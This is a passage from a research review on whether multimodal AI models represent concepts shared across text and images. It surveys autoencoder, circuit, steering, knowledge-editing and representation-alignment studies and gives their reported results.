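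An image feature for surfboards and the several text features it connects to look a lot like linked concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is very different, because it responded to both text and photographs. This difference may arise because the two halves of a dual encoder share no weights, whereas Claude presumably processes text and images in some of the same layers. The autoencoder may also contribute to the difference.

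### Is the split in the model or in the tool?

An autoencoder's basic training does not encourage it to use the same features for a photograph and its caption. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) considered sets of features split between images and text. They proved that if such a set can rebuild every vector exactly, and the vectors for matching photographs and captions are at all similar, then another set can also rebuild every vector exactly while giving each photograph at least one feature in common with its caption. This second set needs at most one extra active feature per input.

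The proof is weaker than it sounds, because the new set may need an extra feature for every captioned photograph in the data. A feature that exists only to connect one photograph with one caption is hardly a concept of a dog. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders that were encouraged to share features, by adding a penalty:

penalty = Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

Here z is each feature's activity on the image, and w is its activity on the caption. If the image and caption each activate one feature at strength 1, the penalty is 2 when the features are different and √2, or about 1.4, when they are the same. Autoencoders trained with this penalty, and with some features randomly masked, learned more features that worked in both modalities. This held for CLIP and for CLAP, a similar model for sound and text.

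Dhimoïla and colleagues used a different rule. They assumed that a feature for something that truly exists in both modalities should have the same average squared activity in each:

mean(zₖ²) on images = mean(zₖ²) on text

The researchers trained autoencoders on a million vectors from each of six dual encoders, adding a very small reward for giving matching images and captions similar features. These autoencoders explained almost as much of the variation in the vectors as ordinary ones. The largest drop was in CLIP, from 85.9 to 83.7 percent. But most of the new autoencoders' features now responded to both images and text, and these features accounted for most of the similarity between images and captions. Only a few very active features were still specific to one modality.

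Removing the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap. Five of the six models still matched images with captions almost as well as before, but the smaller CLIP model got noticeably worse. Some of the removed features represented things that the other modality lacks, such as badly cropped edges in photographs or patterns of names in text. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that the shared features are what connect the modalities, and that ordinary autoencoders don't reveal this.

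An autoencoder rewarded for finding shared features might produce them where none exist. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for this using artificial data with a known answer. When images and text used identical directions for the shared features, the autoencoder with the reward matched the true pattern of activity better than the ordinary one (0.52 versus 0.29). When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward did not seem to make the match worse.

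Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split is largely in the models. They trained one autoencoder on images and another on text, so that neither could influence the other's features. They then paired features that tended to be active on matching photographs and captions, and measured the *cosine distance* (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two directions in each pair.

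| Features compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image features from two training runs | 0.17 |
| Text features from two training runs | 0.17 |
| Image features with matching text features | 0.56 |
| The same, using only the most stable 5 percent of features | 0.27 |

A distance of 0.56 corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees, compared with 34 degrees for features that differ only because of the training run. A constant offset should not cause this, because each autoencoder has its own constant term that can absorb it. Lee and colleagues also compared features without relying on them being active together. For each of 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in the photographs, they found the image feature and the text feature that best picked it out. The mean distance between the two features was 0.51.

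They also proved that when the directions differ, an autoencoder with enough features does best by giving each modality its own feature. If a single feature has to represent both directions, it points halfway between them and loses a fraction (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 of the signal, where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. At the average distance Lee and colleagues measured, ρ is 0.44 and the loss is 28 percent.

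That seems to conflict with how little Dhimoïla and colleagues lost. Perhaps the features they merged had more similar directions than average, or carried little of the total activity, since the few most active features stayed separate. The two groups tested their methods on some of the same models, but Lee and colleagues found that keeping the features separate and pairing them afterwards worked better for finding captions. Using features from CLIP, their method ranked the right caption first for 16 percent of photographs, compared with 5 percent for the equal-activity method and 7 percent for the penalty that Kaushik and colleagues used. It also correctly matched 29 of the 65 labelled kinds of object, compared with 18 and 5 for the other two methods.

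This fits linked concepts, which should have different directions and some mapping between them. But here the researchers supplied the mapping, and CLIP itself only compares the final vectors. The figures are also consistent with a good deal of sharing. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually have a similarity near 0, so 0.44 is high. For the most stable features, the similarity was 0.73, which suggests that part of the average difference comes from features that autoencoders estimate poorly.

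Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is any modality gap, at least one feature has different directions in the two modalities. This is weak evidence for separate concepts, because the feature that differs could be the one for modality itself. In the two-number example, that feature is always on and points one way for text and the other way for images, while the direction for dogs is the same in both.

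Studies of adapter models find a less complete split. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained a single autoencoder on both the image patches and the text tokens inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and report that the two share some features. Many visual features were imprecise, so that one for a park bench might also respond to the grass around it. Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring patches that seemed to belong to the same object and trained the autoencoder so that each feature tended to respond to only one group. The share of features with the same meaning in both modalities rose by 4.3 percent at one layer, although the autoencoder's treatment of text had not changed. Some apparent disagreement between the modalities may therefore come from imprecise visual features.

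The number of multimodal features found also depends on how researchers count them. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 autoencoder features from LLaVA-NeXT-8B, another adapter model. For each feature, a second AI model described what the most activating images had in common, and did the same for the most activating texts. Lanza and colleagues counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, but the multimodal count rises to 223 with a looser similarity threshold and falls to 23 with a stricter one.

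The split therefore seems to come partly from the autoencoder and partly from the model. The number of single-modality features is weak evidence of separate concepts, because changing how the autoencoder is trained can turn most of them into shared features with almost no drawback. The differences in direction are better evidence, since they are larger than the differences between training runs, but Lee and colleagues measured them only in dual encoders.

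### Different components for the same task

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for separation in models whose modalities do share weights. They gave three adapter models (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each once with an image and once with text giving the same information. In the counting task, for example, a model had to count the bananas in a picture or the word "banana" in a list. The other tasks were doing a sum, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, answering a question about a famous person or landmark, and deciding whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

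| Task | Qwen2-7B-VL | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 79 / 71 | 49 / 66 | 89 / 73 |
| Arithmetic | 99 / 68 | 26 / 23 | 99 / 88 |
| Colour by position | 87 / 74 | 77 / 81 | 76 / 46 |
| Facts about people and places | 74 / 68 | 83 / 45 | 81 / 67 |
| Mood of a scene | 97 / 93 | 98 / 70 | 99 / 93 |

Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers with text, then with images. The percentage was higher with text in 13 of the 15 cases.

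To explain this, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuit that each model used for each version of a task. They estimated the effect of replacing each component's activity with its activity on a prompt that had a different answer, then kept the smallest set of important components that preserved over 80 percent of the model's performance. On average, the circuits contained 7 percent of components for text and 15 percent for images, which take up more positions in the input.

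They measured the overlap between the two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either, and corrected it for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − chance overlap) ÷ (1 − chance overlap)

Chance overlap is the overlap expected between two random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones. If the real circuits overlapped by 30 percent and random ones by 10 percent, the corrected overlap would be (30 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 22 percent. The actual corrected overlap averaged 18 percent, which at first looks like strong evidence that the models handle text and images separately.

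Different sets of components can do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues divided the text and image circuits into sections, based on which part of the prompt each section processed, and swapped sections between the two circuits.

| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Performance after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0 | No better than with random components |
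| The question | 12 percent | Nearly as good as before |
| The last position, where the answer forms | 38 percent | Nearly as good as before |

The swaps make the low overlap much weaker evidence against the unified view. The components that Nikankin and colleagues found by asking about text were enough to process a question about an image, and vice versa. This should have failed if the models had separate visual and verbal routes that could each handle only one kind of information. It seems more likely that the network has several sets of components that could do the task, and the search picked a different set each time. If so, even two circuits for the same text task might overlap less than expected.

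The components that process the image itself, however, and those that process the equivalent text could not replace each other. Nikankin and colleagues think this causes the difference in accuracy.

They next compared the vectors for image patches with the vectors for the matching text at each layer. For each patch, they found the most similar text token, then averaged these similarities. The average rose through the network, in line with what Wu and colleagues found. But by the time it was high, the model had already moved most of the information it needed from the image to the later parts of the prompt, so the similarity came too late to be of much use.

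This suggested a way to improve the models without further training, called *back-patching*. The researchers run the model on the image and question as usual and save the patch vectors from a late layer. They then run it again with the saved vectors put into an earlier layer, so the model can use a more text-like version of the image when it processes the question. In Gemma-3-12B, for instance, counting worked best when they moved vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

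Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 percent of the gap between images and text. The gain ranged from 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on the mood of a scene to 0.3 points for Qwen2-7B-VL on facts about people and places. Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best for each task, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions. Accuracy also rose by 3 to 5 points on 3,000 questions from a standard test of visual question answering.

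The image patches pass through some layers twice, so the extra computation alone might explain the improvement. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to text, which can't benefit from becoming more text-like. Text improved less than images in about 79 percent of cases. Repeating the procedure on images also usually made the models worse, which is hard to explain if they only needed more processing.

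These results fit a model that translates images into a form its language layers can use, but does so too slowly. But the tasks were simple and had one-word answers, because the models struggled with harder visual reasoning. The tasks also involved only things that a short text can describe, as does most of the evidence for unified concepts.

### Which kinds of separation count against a unified concept

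Unified concepts are compatible with a constant offset between text and images. The offset may cause errors in a probe trained on one modality, but steering vectors taken from one modality can still work in the other. Unified concepts are also compatible with features for things like badly cropped edges, which are not part of a concept that text and images could share. Under the amodal view, each modality is also processed separately before the common state, and the image components that Nikankin and colleagues could not swap may belong to that earlier stage.

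Different directions for the same thing are harder to reconcile with shared concepts. CLIP compares only its final vectors, so no later layer can bring together directions that differ there. The results from Lee and colleagues therefore favour separate concepts in dual encoders, linked by the partial similarity of their directions. In an adapter model, the same difference at an early layer would be weaker evidence, because later layers could still remove it.

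Separate circuits would favour linked concepts if each circuit worked for only one modality even after the model had recognised what an image showed. The swaps count against this for questions and answers, at least in these tasks, but they don't show what information the image components hold. Those components may only identify that a picture shows a dog, which would make them part of perception. If they also hold knowledge about dogs that the model cannot reach from text, the model has a partly separate visual concept.

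Pixtral-12B correctly answered 83 percent of questions about people and landmarks when given their names, but 45 percent when given their pictures. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model failed to recognise many of the faces and buildings, or recognised them but could not use what it had learned about them from text. If the model held separate concepts joined by a weak link, we would expect the second kind of failure.

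## Does a change made in one modality reach the other?

Researchers can tell whether a model like Pixtral-12B fails to recognise things or has a weak link between its concepts by changing something in the model through one modality and checking whether the change appears in another. Several groups have done this with unified multimodal models, which both write and draw, and their results conflict. Pushing a model towards happiness, using an adjustment calculated from sentences, also makes its pictures happier. But a model that has learned to draw a player's shirt with the right number usually can't say what the number is.

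### Steering vectors that work in both modalities

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a steering vector built from one modality works in the other. Each vector v was the average difference within 100 pairs of opposite inputs:

v = (1/100) · Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

For text, h is the model's state at the last token. For images, an editing program made a happier and a sadder version of a picture, and h is the average state over all the picture's tokens. Zeng and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 and added it to the state of every token the model generated, whether text or image.

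They tried eight properties in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, the three models whose shared weights generate both words and picture codes. For each property, the models described or drew 20 neutral scenes, such as a wooden chair in a large empty room, with the vector applied at a range of strengths. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each output with one produced without the vector and judged which showed more of the property. Its judgements agreed reasonably well with people's.

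Plotting the share of correct judgements against the strength of the vector gives a curve. The area under it, A, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the vector works. *Recovery* compares a vector from the other modality with one from the same modality:

recovery on images = A(text vector on images) ÷ A(image vector on images)

recovery on text = A(image vector on text) ÷ A(text vector on text)

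In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84 percent on images and 74 percent on text. The table gives averages over all three models and over early, middle and late layers.

| Property | Recovery on images | Recovery on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (happy or sad) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age (young or old) | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanliness (clean or dirty) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaos (peaceful or chaotic) | 1.06 | 0.70 |
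| Size (small or large) | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Distance (near or far) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Position (left or right) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Colour (red or blue) | 0.97 | 0.88 |

A recovery above 1 means the vector from text changed pictures more reliably than the vector from pictures did. Zeng and colleagues think this happened mostly because the image vectors were weak in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where A was about 0.44 on images, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Vectors also usually needed a larger push in the other modality than in their own, so a recovery of 84 percent does not mean the same push had 84 percent of the effect.

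The vectors for left and right mostly failed within a single modality too, so their failure across modalities is weak evidence of separate concepts. One likely reason they failed is that an object's position depends on which patches show it. Averaging over all the patches loses that information, and adding the same vector to every patch cannot restore it.

The other vectors worked, which is good evidence that something connects the modalities, but it may not be a single concept. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for emotion had a cosine similarity of 0.47, far above chance. In Emu3.5, however, text vectors still changed the pictures even though the text and image vectors were nearly at right angles for every property except colour. The model may have processed the added vector much like a word in the prompt, then translated it into a picture in later layers.

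Some of the stranger results also look like learned associations. A vector calculated from English sentences and their French translations made UniAR's pictures include mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters. A sentence like "I love apples" means the same in both languages and has nothing to do with roofs, so the vector probably affected the pictures through what the model associates with French. Similarly, a vector for low image resolution made the model write less and describe things as "blurry".

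An earlier study by Yu Wang and Sharon Li, which Zeng and colleagues discuss, found that text vectors worked well on images but image vectors had much less effect on text. Wang and Li mainly used BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating text and images. They also measured the effect on answers to set questions, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured it in free descriptions. Either difference might explain the weaker transfer to text.

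### Facts edited in text and then drawn

Steering relies on what a model has already learned, so a harder test is to give the model a new fact. If researchers edit a model to write that apples are blue, will it also draw a blue apple? Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested this with 2,971 edits. Some changed an object's colour, shape or material, and others changed a relation, such as a person's occupation.

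Gao and colleagues used three standard editing methods, which find and alter weights in the middle layers of a model's language network. They counted a text edit as successful when the model's most likely next token was the start of the new answer. They then asked the model for a picture without mentioning the new fact, and another AI model checked whether the picture showed it.

Edits of relations succeeded up to 92 percent of the time in text, while the best overall result for pictures was 18.5 percent. These figures come from different models, so the table compares text and pictures within each model, using a single editing method, PMET.

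| Model | Correct in text | Correct in a picture | Correct in a picture after writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

For the last column, each model first wrote down what it knew that was relevant to the picture, then used that text when drawing. This helped all three models, though BLIP3o-4B only slightly. Only about half of the written passages contained the new fact, so the edits often failed before drawing began. Even when a passage contained the fact, the picture was often wrong. The models struggled to draw unusual shapes that they had described correctly, which is a limit on their drawing ability rather than on transfer.

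Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* They taught models about fictional characters in text, then asked for pictures based on what the models had learned. Most model designs failed, but writing out the relevant knowledge first helped considerably.

They also gave models problems that required no new knowledge, such as drawing 3 − 2 erasers, or following a short chain of made-up rules to work out which animal to draw. BAGEL succeeded 3 percent of the time when it drew immediately and 51 percent when it reasoned in writing first. BAGEL can do this arithmetic in text, so the low score does not mean it lacks the knowledge. A model that fails to draw a new fact may likewise have stored the fact but not retrieved it before drawing.

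An edit can also change how a model answers one kind of question without changing the underlying concept. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL on about 100 facts, using either recognition or drawing. In one case they replaced "microwave oven" with "rice cooker". Training on either task greatly improved that task but left the other almost unchanged. Facts new to the models transferred slightly better than facts that contradicted their earlier training.

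A model could learn to call a microwave a rice cooker by changing only the last step, where it chooses the word. Its concept of a microwave would stay the same, so we should not expect its drawings to change. New facts are therefore a fairer test than false labels for familiar things.

### Pictures that models can draw but not describe

The reverse failure occurs when models learn from pictures. For *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5) in August 2025 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed to meet about 6 percent of the requirements for an accurate poster, and the descriptions failed to meet 45 percent. For example, the model wrote that Harry Potter was holding a wand on a poster where he holds a sword. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were false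 details like this.

Aerni and colleagues named this *modal aphasia*, and it resembles optic aphasia, in which patients can mime using an object they see but cannot name it. But web pages show film posters much more often than they describe them, so GPT-5 may have had little text to learn from. OpenAI has not published the model's design either, so outsiders cannot be sure that the same network produces both its images and its text.

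To control what the models had learned, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 synthetic portraits from invented names such as "Halsey Welson". Each face had a particular eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. After training, the models drew most of these details correctly. When asked in text to pick the same details from a list, they did little better than guessing, which would be right about 20 percent of the time.

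A second experiment makes it less likely that the models memorised each portrait as a whole without learning anything about eyes or hair. Aerni and colleagues invented words for particular shapes, positions, colours and patterns, and trained the models on 80 percent of the possible combinations. The models could also draw the remaining combinations, so they had learned what each word contributed to a picture. But they mostly could not translate the words into English. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 percent of its pictures, yet did worse than guessing when asked in text what the words for positions meant.

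Li and colleagues ran a similar test, called Knowledge Transfer Probing, with more kinds of fact. They invented 350 things in seven categories, including badges with particular shapes and players with numbered shirts. In training, a prompt might ask for a picture of Arvenbrock's shirt, and only the picture showed that its number was 10. They then asked the models for the number in text. The table shows the percentage each model drew correctly, followed by the percentage it stated correctly.

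| Model | Shirt number | Badge shape | Average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 4 / 0 | 58 / 10 | 31 / 9 |
| GLM-Omni | 72 / 2 | 88 / 20 | 54 / 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 88 / 0 | 98 / 20 | 61 / 20 |

Guessing would score about 20 percent on shapes and 16 percent on average, so most of these models' answers in text were no better than guesses. The comparison favours drawing, because Li and colleagues tested drawing with prompts from the training data but used new questions in text. Aerni and colleagues tested drawing more fairly, with unfamiliar combinations of words, and found a similar gap.

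### What practice with other facts changes

Li and colleagues then tried to close the gap without teaching the models the missing answers. They gave the models extra examples about half of the things and tested them on the other half, whose numbers, shapes and other attributes had appeared only in pictures. Some models received only text questions and answers. Others also received *interleaved* examples, in which the model draws the thing, examines the drawing and then answers.

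| Model | No extra examples | Text examples | Text and interleaved examples | The same, drawing before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

The first three columns are for answers given directly in text. Interleaved examples raised every model's average. SenseNova-U1's score for shapes rose from 20 to 84 percent, but all three models still scored 0 on shirt numbers. When the models drew the shirt before answering, BAGEL got 4 percent of the numbers right, GLM-Omni got 36 percent and SenseNova-U1 got 20 percent.

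A model that draws first can read the answer off its own picture, so this improvement does not require shared knowledge. The result for shapes is more informative, because SenseNova-U1 could not have learned the shape of one badge from questions about other badges. It must have stored the shape while learning to draw, in a form that it could use in text after some practice. This counts against the idea that a model can never use in text what it learns from pictures. But if the model already had a single concept of each badge, it should not have needed the practice.

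Learning to draw seems to be an important part of interleaved training. When Li and colleagues kept the interleaved examples in GLM-Omni's training but stopped it from learning from their pictures, its average fell from 26.9 to 13.7 percent. Learning to produce a picture before answering apparently helped the model connect the picture with the answer, even when it later answered without drawing.

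### Would the facts transfer within text?

If a model learns a fact from pictures but can't use it in text, that is evidence about modalities only if the model could have carried the fact from one form of text to another. Language models often can't. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" may not learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on sentences that name an author before her book may fail to answer who wrote the book. The training sentences and the question are both text, so separate concepts for different modalities cannot be the cause.

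Aerni and colleagues think modal aphasia has a similar cause. Training data contains many examples of one kind of output and few of the other. For example, a film's title is often followed by its poster but rarely by a description of the poster. A model may learn to produce only what usually comes next.

The comparison is not exact, though. The reversal curse swaps the question and the answer, while Aerni and colleagues gave the model the same name both times and changed only the kind of answer. A closer control would keep the name and change the form of the text. Researchers could train a model to write computer code that draws Arvenbrock's shirt, and then ask for the number in ordinary English. They could then calculate how much of the loss is due to the change of modality:

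cost of changing modality = transfer between two forms of text − transfer between pictures and text

If 30 percent of what the model learned carried over from code to English, and 20 percent from pictures to English, changing modality would account for only 10 points of the loss. Most of it would come from asking for the fact in a new way.

Gao and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation for edited facts. When they moved an edited object into a new setting but still named it and asked about the same property, success in text fell to about 30 percent of its original level. For edits of this kind made with PMET, success in pictures was between 16 and 26 percent of success in text, depending on the model. Much of the apparent gap between modalities may therefore come from edits that work only with the original wording.

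The figures are not fully comparable, because a picture can also be wrong when the model draws badly. Even so, given these figures, the edited facts are much weaker evidence of separate concepts than the gap between 92 and 18.5 percent suggests. The invented faces and shirts are better evidence, because the models learned them from many training examples and could use them with more than one prompt or in new combinations. Without a text-only control, though, it is unclear how much of the failure is due to modality.

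### Do the models share weights between drawing and writing?

Writing and drawing are partly separate in all three models that Gao and colleagues edited, which makes the failures somewhat less surprising. In each, a language network processes the prompt and passes its representations to a separate network that draws. The edits changed only the language network.

Gao and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the drawing network's average input before and after an edit. In Ovis-U1 the distance was 0.018, but it was more than eight times as large (0.154) when the model wrote about the fact first. The edit was apparently strong enough to change the next word but too weak, or in the wrong direction, to change the picture. These results are stronger evidence about the connection between two networks than about whether one network can have unified concepts.

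SenseNova-U1, which drew 88 percent of the shirt numbers but stated none, also keeps some of its processing separate. SenseTime's *NEO-unify* describes the model's architecture as a "mixture of transformers", which gives different kinds of processing their own weights. SenseTime has also frozen the understanding branch while an independent part handled generation. BAGEL has separate branches too, so training either model to draw may mostly change weights that it doesn't use to answer questions.

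But this cannot explain all the failures. Aerni and colleagues trained only the language network in Janus-Pro and Harmon, which these models use for both drawing and writing. The models therefore stored everything they learned about the faces in shared weights, yet they still could not describe the faces. GLM-Omni, which learns to predict words and picture codes with a single objective, drew 72 percent of the shirt numbers but stated only 2 percent. Training may therefore build separate routes for drawing and writing even through shared weights.

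Sharing seems to matter more for skills. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, studied counting, spatial relations and text in images. In models with a fully shared network and a single visual encoder, training a skill in either understanding or generating images consistently improved it in the other. Models with more separate parts showed little or no such improvement. For example, training a closely integrated model to count objects in photographs helped it draw the right number.

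Some skills can transfer even between separate branches. *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) reports that training BAGEL to produce certain kinds of image can improve its answers to corresponding questions about images. *UMM-JEPA* (2026), summarising several controlled studies, reports that training on understanding helps generation, but that training on generation does not consistently help understanding. The steering results are similarly asymmetric, since vectors from text generally worked better on images than vectors from images did on text.

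Sharing more weights does not always help, because the tasks can compete for them. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), joint training made a fully shared network better at understanding images but worse at generating them. When text and images had separate weights, joint training made understanding worse and generation better. If a fact fails to transfer in a shared network, the cause might therefore be this competition as well as the lack of a route from one task to the other.

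### General properties and particular facts

These results could be reconciled if models share general properties across modalities but tie facts about particular things to the modality in which they learned them. Happiness applies to many people, scenes and stories, so a shared representation of it would be widely useful. The number on Arvenbrock's shirt is useful only when someone mentions Arvenbrock, and if a model has only learned to draw the shirt, its training has never required it to put the number into words.

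This account would be wrong if general properties learned in one modality also failed to transfer to the other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects. The researchers trained some models with yellow objects in the captions and questions about images but not in the drawing examples. They trained others with yellow only in the drawing examples. They compared both with models trained without any yellow, and repeated the test for other colours and four other kinds of property.

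| Property | From understanding images to drawing | From drawing to understanding images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | No transfer | No transfer |
| Shape | No transfer | No transfer |
| Spatial relation | Some | Almost none |
| Size | Some | Almost none |
| Count | Some | Slight |

Yellow is as general a property as any, so the simple version of the account fails, at least for these models. They may be unusually unlikely to share concepts between text and images, because they process the two with separate *feed-forward* weights, which a layer applies to each token individually.

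The properties that transferred are nearly the opposite of those in the steering experiments, where red and blue had high recovery in both directions and left and right failed. Here colours failed, while spatial relations learned from captions and questions helped with drawing. There does not seem to be a fixed set of properties that models share across modalities.

How the models learned each property may explain more. UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid were presumably trained on many examples of red and blue in both words and pictures before anyone steered them. The models trained on simple scenes had examples of yellow in only one modality, and GLM-Omni had been given Arvenbrock's number only in pictures. Barsalou's grounded theory predicts this pattern because it implies that transfer works best for things a system has often encountered in both modalities together. A hub could also develop this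 way if a model has to learn which visual and verbal states should lead to it.

Learning in one modality can still make learning in the other easier. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* later taught its models the missing colours and shapes. Models that had already drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never encountered it. Their accuracy, averaged over this extra training, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Answering questions about a colour first gave models almost no advantage in learning to draw it. Models could apparently use what they had learned from drawing in text once they had learned a connection, as SenseNova-U1 did with the badge shapes.

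These results favour linked concepts over unified ones for things a model has learned in only one modality. They don't show whether the links eventually produce a common concept or only allow separate ones to work together. "Stored by route of access" is also too strong a description, because practice with other facts gave SenseNova-U1 access to shapes it had learned only from pictures. A better description may be that training determines which routes a model can use to reach a fact, wherever the fact is stored.

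A particular fact that transferred immediately would count against even this weaker version. The closest case so far comes from questions about which of two invented countries was larger on a map. After training only on pictures, SenseNova-U1 answered 68 percent of them correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent. But there were only 50 questions, and Li and colleagues tested three models on seven categories, so one result this good could be luck.

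A better test would separate how general a piece of knowledge is from whether the model learned it in one modality or both. Researchers could teach a model particular facts, such as the colours of invented buildings, in both modalities, and a new general property, such as an unfamiliar texture, in only one. They could then disable the components the model uses to state a building's colour and ask it to draw the building. If models share only general properties across modalities, the drawing should keep the right colour, and the model should be able to use the new texture in both modalities. If they share only what they learned in both, the drawing should lose the colour, and the model should be able to use the texture only in the modality where it learned it.

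## Do larger and jointly trained models converge on shared concepts?

Models such as BAGEL and GLM-Omni, which learned to draw facts they could not state in words, are probably much smaller than the leading models. If the separation between text and images fades as models grow, its consequences will be temporary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known reason to expect it to fade. The paper proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

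The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and sentences as shadows, or *projections*, of the same world. Leads appear near dogs in photographs, and the word "lead" appears near the word "dog" in text, because people walk dogs on leads. A model has to capture such regularities to predict either kind of data well. Better vision models and better language models should therefore come to represent the relationship between dogs and leads in similar ways.

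Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that do not. Under certain conditions, the similarity between two of their vectors approaches:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so both networks should learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues expect real models to get closer to this as they grow, because few representations work for many tasks and a bigger network is more likely to find one.

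### How to compare two separate models

A vision model's vectors and a language model's vectors often have different lengths and always have different axes, so researchers compare which items each model treats as similar. For *mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*, they take a set of captioned photographs. They find the k photographs nearest to each photograph in the vision model, and the k captions nearest to its caption in the language model. They then count how many neighbours the two lists share:

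alignment = mean(shared neighbours ÷ k)

Here is an invented example with five animals and k = 2:

| Animal | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, goldfish | ½ |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, shark | ½ |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, goldfish | ½ |
| Goldfish | shark, cat | cat, shark | 1 |
| Shark | goldfish, wolf | wolf, goldfish | 1 |

The vision model mostly groups animals that look alike, while the language model also groups pets with pets and hunters with hunters. The alignment is 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.7, but chance alone would give 0.5 because each animal has only four possible neighbours. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, so chance would give about 0.01.

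*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares two models using every pair of items. Researchers list how similar the items in each pair are according to each model, remove averages, and measure how well the two lists match on a scale from 0 to 1. The score therefore also depends on the similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues doubted that such comparisons matter much, so they preferred to compare nearest neighbours. They found only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same modality.

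### The evidence for convergence

Using the nearest-neighbour measure, Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, and they left open whether the shortfall from perfect alignment was noise or a real difference.

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) tested how well a linear formula could predict a language model's vectors from a vision model's, and the reverse, for 1,000 captioned photographs. Prediction worked best in the middle and late layers. Rotating the photographs slightly had little effect, but removing everything except the background made prediction much worse. Scrambling the words of the captions also made them much harder to predict from the pictures. The agreement between the models therefore seems to depend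 more on what a scene contains than on how the picture or sentence presents it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that some of the measured alignment may come from spurious correlations. Such correlations are unlikely to explain these results, because the scores fell to around zero when He and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions.

It is less clear whether the trend continues in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test and found that the trend levels off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) found that the answer depends on the captions. It compared 21 language models' scores on a general-knowledge exam with their alignment to the vision model DINOv3. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy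 captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so detail alone does not explain the difference.

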